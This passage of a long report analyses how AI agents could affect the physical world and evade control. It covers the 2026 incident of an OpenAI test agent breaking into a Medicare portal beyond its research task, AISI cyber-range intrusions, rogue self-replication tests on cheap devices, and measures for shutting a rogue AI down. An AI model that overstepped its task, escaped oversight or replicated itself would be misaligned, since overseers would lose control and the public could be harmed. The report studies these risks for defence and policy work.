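Licences may also have less effect on the order than Kaufman suggests. American technicians who work on refrigerant circuits need a federal certificate, so even air-conditioning repair is not fully open to novices. But apprentices in many trades already work under somebody else's licence, and a firm might put one licensed electrician in charge of a dozen guided beginners. How quickly mistakes show up may be a better guide to which jobs come first. A beginner can replace a thermostat and find out within minutes whether the heating works. Work that somebody can test with a meter before leaving is also a better candidate than work that looks fine until it fails.

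Dividing a job into an easy 90 per cent and a difficult 10 per cent has a similar problem. As Kaufman acknowledges, it works only if somebody can tell the parts apart in advance. A beginner may discover the difficult part only after opening the wall.

Kaufman thinks the change would be economically productive but mostly bad. He mainly worries that AI advances would lead to further advances more quickly, leaving society less time to prepare and making companies more likely to rush out immature technology. The worst outcome he has in mind is that AI kills everyone. Finding and training skilled people takes time, which now slows some AI progress, and guided workers would remove part of that delay.

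### Robots that build robots

Kaufman's guided workers resemble the first of three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. In that stage, AI systems direct human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories, and with current physical technology they could copy themselves about once a year. The third is manufacturing atom by atom, close to what Yudkowsky imagined in the beaker. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether output could eventually double every week and how far natural resources would limit it.

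A tenfold increase is a lot to expect from better instructions. If half of all workers have desk jobs and they all move to physical work, the physical workforce doubles, but each worker must still produce five times as much. Good direction can prevent mistakes and idle time, but a factory that already runs day and night needs more machines to increase output, and someone has to build them first.

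The yearly figure for robot factories has some independent support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, started from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. These show roughly how much steel, power and machinery it takes to make more of them. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and there would be little point in building many more factories without workers to staff them. If robots supplied the labour, most output could go into expansion. Binder calculates that production could then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

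The calculation assumes an AI that can do any remote job as well as a person and can therefore also operate robots. Binder says current systems are not close to this. The weak point is the step from desk work to robots, because Claude wrote software for the robot dog many times faster than people did but still lost control of the ball. Binder would reply that some remote jobs demand fast reactions and spatial judgement, so an AI that could do all of them would have those skills.

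Binder also considers what happens if some tasks are hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could leave the other 19 to machines, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people can switch to the remaining task, which is easier if it is carrying boxes than if it is surgery. Regulation could slow automation, but Binder doubts it would stop it, because a state that banned the robots would lose the business to its neighbours.

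Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, object to the goal of automating all human labour. They consider some attempts at it "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds, and want more research on AI that makes teams of people more capable. Kaufman's guided electrician is a doubtful example of such AI, because a worker who only follows instructions gets a job but doesn't gain much skill.

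Even on Binder's assumptions, total production would at first take several years to double, while robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions a year. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, nearly three times IDC's figure for 2025. If shipments kept tripling every year, they would pass ten million a year in about five years. The robots would also have to become much more useful, since most current ones entertain people or collect data.

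### Who can still refuse

An electrician asked by an agent to disable a fire alarm will know what the job means, but a beginner guided step by step may hear only "disconnect the red wire from the third terminal". The beginner can refuse but has less reason to, and is easier to replace because the next person needs no training either. If Kaufman is right that workers will pay less attention as the instructions improve, fewer of them will ask what a job is for.

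Guided workers would still have power as a group. A tenfold rise in output that depended on human labour would need an enormous number of people, and production would stop if enough of them walked out. Binder expects factories to employ more people during the early boom in robot building, when workers who quit could easily find another job. Their power would shrink as the robots they had built took over the work.

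Someone operating a robot remotely can refuse too, and can see at least what its camera shows. But the operator may be in another country and know nothing about the building. An agent could also pass the controls to someone else without waiting for anyone to travel. If a robot needs no operator, nobody on site has to agree to each job. Its owner can still switch it off, and people still repair it, at least until AI systems become self-sufficient.

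Binder argues that once robots build robots, the loss of leverage extends from workers to citizens. Governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave people some hold over their rulers. A government that lives on oil money can already ignore its population, and full automation could put every government in that position. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, but a government with enough robots would not have to rely on soldiers.

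## Effects that need no hired hands: breaches and persuasion

A disembodied agent can do harm without hiring anyone. Taskers, baristas, laboratory staff and the people who steer robots can all refuse a job, but an agent needs nobody's agreement for what it can do entirely by computer. It can also persuade some people to help without pay.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Its task, part of a test run, was ordinary desk research on public spending on medicines, according to Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026). The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses to reconstruct what happened.

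The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare. It got in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

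OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept access to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The test file is the most worrying detail, since an agent that can create a file on a server may also be able to alter existing files.

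Nobody at Services Australia appears to have noticed the intrusion. OpenAI had a record of what the agent did, but its security team wrote up the incident only after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", finishing by 12 August. The company told the agency by email at 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

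The first part of this delay is easier to excuse. Nobody can read billions of runs, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones, and a research task about medicine spending doesn't sound suspicious. The second part is harder to excuse because OpenAI knew by 12 August which agency to write to.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, examined the case and found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which work well for malicious attacks but not for unfamiliar incidents like this one. It predicts more such cases and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed comparable ones outside Australia.

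OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

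A duty to report quickly would have helped only partly. If OpenAI's security team learned of the breach around 12 August, an email that day would have cut the delay from 83 days to 54. Cutting it further would have required a person or program to monitor the agent while it worked.

### A better-defended network

A public statistics portal is a fairly easy target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents a harder one called Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network took five months to design, build and secure. An American security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

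AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the protected part of the network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

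For $168, an agent could hire six people on RentAHuman for an errand each, but hardly a team of human intruders.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff to notice an intrusion and respond. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one standard Windows protection was off and that the network was small and unlike most real ones, with no cloud services and no real users. However, AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

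The lack of defenders is the most important of these conditions, because security staff are the people most likely to stop an intruder. But real security staff do not always notice an intrusion. Teams from the American cybersecurity agency CISA tested two critical infrastructure organisations by breaking into them, and gained far-reaching control of both networks. Only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a network with defenders can still behave much like AISI's simulation.

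### How an intrusion can move a machine

Neither the Medicare portal nor Zero Energy controlled physical equipment, but many other computers do. At a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a small industrial computer compares it with a target and starts or stops a pump. Staff watch the readings on a screen and can change the target from there.

Anyone who gains control of that screen can also change the target, and the pump will then overfill the tank or let it run dry. An intruder needs no accomplice on site, because the waterworks has already installed a machine that does the physical work and follows instructions from a network.

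As with Stuxnet, though, intrusion is much better for breaking things than for making them. An agent that takes control of a pump can use it to flood a basement, for example, but not to build another pump.

Several barriers may stand between an office computer and the pump. A careful operator keeps the control system on a separate network so that someone who breaks into the email cannot reach it, although companies often connect the two networks for convenience. Some safety devices do not use software. A float can cut the power when the water gets too high, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever the computer's commands. Many machines also have a switch that lets a person on site take over from the computer.

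In December 2015, human attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, cutting off about 225,000 customers without needing anyone at the substations. Staff restored power within hours because they could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. A utility that had automated its substations and let most of its field staff go would have taken longer to recover.

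A hand switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Operators who get all their readings from the computer may see a normal water level while the tank overflows. They can check the level against a simple gauge on the tank, which the intruder cannot change, but somebody has to walk over and read it.

Australia's cybersecurity agency has called AI an "unprecedented" threat and says foreign states and other hackers are using it to attack faster and on a larger scale, including against critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*, 2026). The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings about cyber threats of all kinds last year, 80 per cent more than the year before. The total gives little indication of how many attacks involved AI, or how many came close to reaching physical equipment such as pumps.

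### Asking for money

An agent that can't break into a system may be able to persuade someone to help for free. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the last experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, paid a base rate of £140 an hour, tried to get people to donate real money to Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

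The other experiments, which measured opinions about British policies, suggest that the AI advantage comes at least partly from writing more and faster. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points. The AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

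All the conversations took place in text. A canvasser may do better in person, where speed and volume matter less because nobody can produce 294 words in a second. A donation to a famous charity is also easy to agree to. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people to give money, which an agent could use to hire help, but not that it can persuade them to do something risky or strange.

The researchers had also arranged for people to take part in these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a subject to come up before trying to persuade someone. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income,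 a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of that group then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The secret version shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no change. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

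The main difficulty was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secret version had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant. Even then, 40 per cent never had a conversation that mentioned it, although the researchers were paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

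Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. On the study's broader measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight secret weeks. If the secret version had no effect on people who never encountered the topic, its effect on the rest would be about two-thirds larger than the average, and the effect of the open conversation would still be six times as large. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is evidently much less persuasive than an argument someone has sat down to have.

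Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. That is reassuring about elections, where a small average shift in opinion has little effect unless the vote is close, but less so about an agent looking for helpers, which doesn't need to change the average person's mind. If it writes to 10,000 people and one in a thousand agrees to do what it asks, it has ten helpers.

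An agent of this kind can also ask outright, as the more successful chatbot did, but any of the 9,990 people who saw the request and said no could report it. An agent with a harmful plan would have to hide its purpose, and would again face the problem of relying on strangers who do not know what they are helping with.

### Volunteers in a park

A small event in San Francisco is a harmless example of this. AI Village is a public project in which several AI models, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work towards a goal. In 2025 the organisers asked four agents to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. That June, 23 people gathered in Dolores Park to hear it.

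The agents wrote the story, chose a public park as the venue and advertised the event online. People did everything that had to happen in the park. The guests had to come and listen, and a volunteer hosted the evening. Without the host, the agents could not have spoken to the guests.

The result was less than a quarter of the target, but it cost no wages. Unlike the people who waited for the imaginary Halloween parade, the guests knew that AI agents had invited them, and this was probably the main attraction. That novelty will wear off, as it seems to have at the shop in San Francisco. An agent with an ordinary cause, such as cleaning up a beach, might still find volunteers as human organisers do.

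### What a check on hired labour would miss

Even if RentAHuman and every similar site had screened each job perfectly, and employers had done the same with every instruction an agent gave their staff, that would not have affected the Medicare breach, because the agent hired nobody. Such screening also would not affect other harms that consist of copying, changing or deleting data, shutting down a service that people rely on, or damaging equipment controlled over a network.

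Screening paid jobs would also miss volunteers and donors. A person who follows somebody because a friendly correspondent asked them to does the same harm as a tasker paid to do it, but no marketplace has a record of the request.

An employee deceived by an agent is even harder to spot. For example, an agent might send a waterworks technician a convincing message, supposedly from head office, asking for a valve to be closed during maintenance. The technician is already on the payroll and authorized to operate the valve, so neither the payment nor the access would look unusual. The best safeguard is probably a rule that the technician must first call head office on a number that did not come from the message.

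Other people are better placed than job screeners to catch these harms. Security staff can notice an intruder, an operator can compare the screen with the gauge, and a volunteer can ask who is behind the invitation. The company running an agent can also notice all of this if it reads the agent's records sooner than OpenAI did.

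## The computers, power and upkeep an agent depends on

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal hired nobody, but it needed computers throughout, and OpenAI could have stopped it by ending the test run. Every agent runs on computers, often in two places. A small program on the owner's machine keeps track of the task and uses the tools, while the model that makes the decisions runs in another company's data centre. If Google cut off access to Gemini, Mona would stop working, even partway through an order.

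To avoid depending on such a company, an agent would need its own copy of a model and a place to run it, which is the harder of the two to find. The copy may be easy to get, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the best of these models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

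### Moving a model and running it

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it could transfer the model in about 13 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits a second could do it in under a day.

The model could be copied to almost any computer with a big enough disk, but very few of those computers could run it at a useful speed. For that, it has to fit in the chips' fast memory, with room left for the text it is working on. That takes roughly eight chips with 192 gigabytes each, or 1,536 gigabytes in all. A server of this kind costs several hundred thousand dollars and draws about 14 kilowatts, as much as a dozen average American homes. Renting one at an assumed $4 per chip per hour costs $32 an hour, or about $280,000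 a year.

Smaller models can run in many more places. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 300-word email takes about 17 minutes, and a job of a million tokens takes a month.

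Saxton then tried a much smaller model on the cheap computer that controls some of his household devices. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to operate. It followed the rules, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

| Model | Size of file | Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second | Enough to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | Eight data-centre chips |
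| 26 billion parameters | 26 gigabytes, at one byte each | 21 seconds | 15 TV boxes, about $825, very slowly |
| 1 billion parameters, compressed | 768 megabytes | 0.6 seconds | A single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory |

Developers keep making small models more capable, so the hardware needed for a given level of skill keeps getting cheaper.

### Which steps agents can manage

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, acquire computers and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale once agents were capable enough. It was reasoning about future agents and did not test whether any existing agent could do this.

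AISI built RepliBench, a set of tests that separately measure the skills of obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computers, copying the model onto them and keeping access afterwards. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computers, and had more trouble copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there.

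An agent would have to complete all these stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages and only one try, it would get through all four about 13 per cent of the time. Retrying would improve those odds, but each failure would give someone a chance to notice it. The tests were also simplified. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to. At the time, AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to replicate.

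RepliBench includes a task in which agents must pass the identity checks that financial services require, but AISI gives no separate score for it. These checks may matter more than the 60 per cent figure suggests, since an agent could be good at everything else and still fail to open an account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on self-supporting agents, predicts that they will have trouble with banks and so depend on computing providers that accept cryptocurrency. The agents would also have to earn at least as much as they spent on computing, storage and fees. Mona would fall short of that on many days, even with somebody else paying for the café and two baristas.

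A server that distributes files costs far less than one that runs a large model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that rent servers for distributing files and start further agents according to economic settings they inherit. A person has to start only the first agent. The tests used replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace for rented servers, which is a sensible way to check the software but doesn't show whether real sellers would ask questions or close an account.

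An agent could also take over computers instead of paying for them, and the newest results show more progress here. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

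Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they had left one way into the devices unprotected. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the tests left out some security steps. The models that completed the sequence were larger than those suited to such devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with working replicators possible soon afterwards.

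The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out in February, before Zhou and Freeman's study and before OpenAI's models took over AISI's hardest test network. Both results are relevant to gaining access, but neither shows that an agent could stay hidden from people looking for it.

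### The people behind the machines

An agent that has found a computer to run on still needs somebody to maintain the machine. In 2024, Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused nearly three-fifths of these interruptions. At that rate, a server with eight chips would have such a fault about once every 15 months.

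Software handled nearly all of Meta's interruptions, usually by restarting the work. Technicians still have to find and replace broken parts, and other people maintain the pumps and fans that keep the room cool. A large data centre takes thousands of workers to build, but often only a few hundred or fewer to run and maintain.

The building also needs power, which depends on power station operators, line crews and, where the station burns gas, the people who keep the gas flowing. Most of them work for other companies and don't know which AI models they are supporting. If the supply fails, backup generators typically have enough fuel on site for a day or two, after which someone has to deliver more.

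Spare parts have the longest supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints their finest patterns with machines from a single manufacturer, the Dutch company ASML, which buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Much of the knowledge involved is tacit, as in biology. A factory can lose weeks of production because one chemical is slightly impure.

### Whether AI could do without maintainers

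In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, asked whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by working through nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

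Nuclear war does not seem to be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Disease is more plausible, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would therefore have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. It could also make the planet uninhabitable with a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, if it could get them manufactured without anyone stopping it.

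The team concluded that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an aim, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to support it. It would need to keep running because killing everyone would take further work after society had begun to collapse. This last requirement follows from the upkeep of compute, since an AI that killed the line crews and technicians too early would soon lose power.

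The requirement applies much less to harms smaller than extinction, because an AI that only wanted to steal money or bring down a government could leave the technicians at work.

How soon AI systems could become self-sufficient depends partly on how much they would have to do for themselves. Cotra and Lee's disagreement over the timing concerns both robots and the industries that support them. Swapping parts in a data centre is one of the easier jobs to automate, because the racks are standardised and the floor is flat, but making the parts is much harder to automate.

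An AI with many chips would not have to make new ones immediately. If a tenth of its chips failed for good each year, half would still work after six and a half years. That is close to the rate of chip faults in Meta's run, but permanent losses would probably be lower, since a restart clears some faults. An AI could use those years to learn to make chips, perhaps starting with older and simpler designs. It could also make do with smaller models. These are the best reasons to think self-sufficiency could come well before robots can do everything people do.

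Every industry in the supply chain relies on others. A robot that replaces chips needs motors and batteries, and the factory that makes the motors needs copper, bearings and repairs. Even if 95 per cent of this work were automated, the machines would still stop if nobody did the rest. Power would also fail long before the chips did, unless the AI had solar panels and batteries, or robots that could run a power station. Robots that can build other robots would solve much of this, if they are developed.

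*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, questions whether an AI needs to replace people at all. An AI that had gained control could order people to do the work, and could give them a false reason for making weapons. Governments have organised genocides with fairly simple technology by getting some people to kill others. The AI would not have to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

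An AI could indeed plan around its dependence by keeping the technicians until the robots were ready, so the need for maintainers would only delay extinction. But this argument starts from an AI that already has control, and the dependence matters most before that point, when technicians and power companies can still refuse to maintain or power it.

A rogue agent might not need orders or threats to get data-centre staff to cooperate. They already replace parts for a wage without knowing what the computers are doing, and an agent that paid its bills would look to them like any other customer. Although they could switch it off in a minute, they would need a reason to do so.

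### Customer checks and switching off

Compute is a good chokepoint in that few companies control it. A handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60 per cent of the world market for cloud computing in 2025. A cloud firm that refuses to serve an agent stops it from running on the firm's servers, whereas an agent can keep running after a bank closes an account.

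Cloud firms are less able to see what they are serving. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American firms verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would catch an agent with no legal person behind it, but not one using a real company's account. Firms also have good reasons not to look inside their customers' work, which may include medical records or trade secrets.

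Companies that rent out servers can see how much computing each customer uses, so a large operation is easier to notice than a small one. Renting a single server with eight chips is not unusual. But suppose an agent wanted to run a million copies of the trillion-parameter model, and each server could run 100 at once. It would need 10,000 servers, with 80,000 chips, and about 140 megawatts of power. At the rent assumed earlier, that would cost $2.8 billion a year. The agent could make the servers less conspicuous by spreading them over thousands of accounts, but it would still have to earn the money to pay for them. Checks on large customers could therefore do a lot to prevent the huge populations of AI that Amodei describes, though they would do very little to help find one stray copy.

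Customer checks also don't cover anyone who owns the hardware. A criminal group that has bought a server can run an agent on it for years, and an agent spread across other people's TV boxes isn't a customer of any computing provider. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator spread this way would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off.

It would also have little computing power. They expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If one group of 15 boxes doubled every three days, it would grow to about a million boxes in seven weeks. At 0.39 tokens a second for each group, the groups together would produce about 26,000 tokens a second, which a few data-centre servers could match. A million hijacked boxes could still do damage, for example by flooding a website with traffic. But an agent would have to give up most of its computing power to escape the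 cloud firms, at least until small models and cheap devices improve. Reuters reports that Anthropic wants people to make such devices harder to break into, which would also help against ordinary malware.

People have to know which computers a rogue agent is using before they can switch it off. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, one of their main needs was to identify who or what was behind the attack, since that would shape the international response. A government that blamed a foreign state for an escaped agent's attack might start a conflict and leave the agent running.

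### Measures of last resort

If an agent had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe, a government might consider measures that would also do enormous harm to people. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three such measures that the United States could conceivably carry out quickly by itself.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where each would release an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the pulses might not destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and data centres may be better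 protected than the power grid that people rely on. Nobody could know how well the method works without trying it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hard to complete. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that operate them have their headquarters in the United States. If all 13 stopped, stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean cutting off more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disconnecting the busiest exchanges and cables would slow an AI's spread, but it would also disrupt payments, public safety and industry.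 Copies already running would remain, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

The third option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. One version would copy itself onto as many computers as possible to use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The defenders would have an advantage because they could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computers wherever it could. But restrictions that kept the hunting AI under human control might also make it too weak to win, and without them it could become a second threat. Vermeer considers this approach the most likely of the three to work, but calls it highly speculative.

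Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is reliable and that governments should put more effort into prevention and planning with other countries. The paper leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre. But it says that authorities who knew where the AI was would probably do better to cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region than to use a pulse.

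The paper also assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which is the hardest case. If the AI still needed them, people could stop delivering parts and wait for its hardware to fail, but on the earlier estimate half of its chips would be working six years later. Cutting the power would be much faster, but if the AI had spread across a region's computers, this would also affect the region's homes, waterworks and hospitals.

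## Crimes directed from abroad through local helpers

A rogue AI agent is hard to switch off if no one knows where it is running. Police have a similar problem with people who organise crimes from another country, because they often can't identify the organisers, and can't arrest them even if they do. Like a disembodied agent, these organisers need people at the scene to act for them, so past cases are evidence on whether relying on helpers exposes a plot. Court and government records describe two kinds of case in detail. Russia's Wagner Group commissioned an arson attack in London, and North Korean programmers took remote jobs at American companies with the help of Americans who looked after their laptops.

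### The fire in Leyton

The Wagner Group was a private military company with close ties to the Russian state, which took direct control of it after a failed revolt in June 2023. One of its new roles was recruiting people in Europe. According to the sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), it did this through a Telegram channel with over 500,000 subscribers, which published at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 inviting people in Europe to act against Ukraine's supporters. Anyone interested was told to contact a user called "Privet Bot".

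Dylan Earl, a drug dealer from Leicestershire who was 20 at the time of the fire, joined a Wagner chat group in June 2023 and was soon exchanging messages with Privet Bot and another profile, Lucky Strike. His contact told him to use the Cold War spy series *The Americans* as a manual, according to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*. His first mission was to burn down a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that sent aid and Starlink satellite equipment to Ukraine.

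Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, a contact in south London. Reeves recruited Nii Mensah, a friend from college, and Mensah recruited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena brought a driver he knew through his mother. Late on 20 March 2024 they drove to Leyton, buying petrol on the way. Rose lit the fire while Mensah streamed it live to Earl. The fire took 60 firefighters to control and caused about £1.3 million of damage. Nobody was hurt, although the nearest flats were five metres away.

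| | Part in the fire | Knew it was for Wagner? | Promised | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Organised it remotely | Yes | £9,000 | 17 years |
| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Only afterwards | £8,000 | 12 years |
| Mensah | Recruited two others, filmed the fire | Only afterwards | £20,000 | 9 years |
| Rose | Poured and lit the petrol | Only afterwards | Not stated | 8 years 10 months |
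| Asmena | Found the driver, waited in the car | Only afterwards | Not stated | 7 years |

The terms for Earl, Reeves and Rose include other offences, such as Earl's cocaine dealing. The court acquitted the driver.

Reeves and Mensah expected £28,000 between them, three times what Earl was due to receive, so either Earl planned to pay them from his drug money or somebody was lying. Earl told a psychiatrist that he got €5,000 in cryptocurrency. The judge says that Earl's contacts found the attack clumsy and apparently refused to pay in full. The BBC reports that they paid less because Earl had gone ahead early without approval. Reeves heard that he would get nothing, and there is no evidence that Mensah got his money.

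Four of the five men didn't know whom they were working for, but they knew they were setting fire to a building. After Reeves learned about Wagner, he boasted about it to a friend and then approached Mensah about a second job, an attack on a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair owned by a prominent Russian dissident. Earl also wanted to kidnap the owner.

Counter-terrorism detectives took over the fire investigation from local officers after police learned of an arson attack on another of the company's warehouses, in Madrid, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. Two fires at the same company suggested a campaign, though either one alone could have passed for an ordinary crime.

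The men at the scene left plenty of evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* lists security footage, traffic cameras, phone records, a car registered to the driver and a knife with Rose's DNA on it. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and found his messages to Wagner on his phone. They arrested Reeves and Mensah the following week, before anyone could attack the Mayfair businesses.

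The trail ended at Privet Bot. As the judge put it, "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture".

None of the helpers seems to have raised the alarm. Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from Earl, had part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire. He later agreed to arrange the attack on the wine shop for £25,000. He did not tell the police what he knew, and was sentenced to nine years for this and for drug dealing. The case is a reason to doubt that a plot will be exposed because it involves many helpers. But Earl was looking for people who would commit a crime for money, and ordinary employees might be less willing to help an AI agent that had to rely on them.

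### More sabotage with fewer Russian officers

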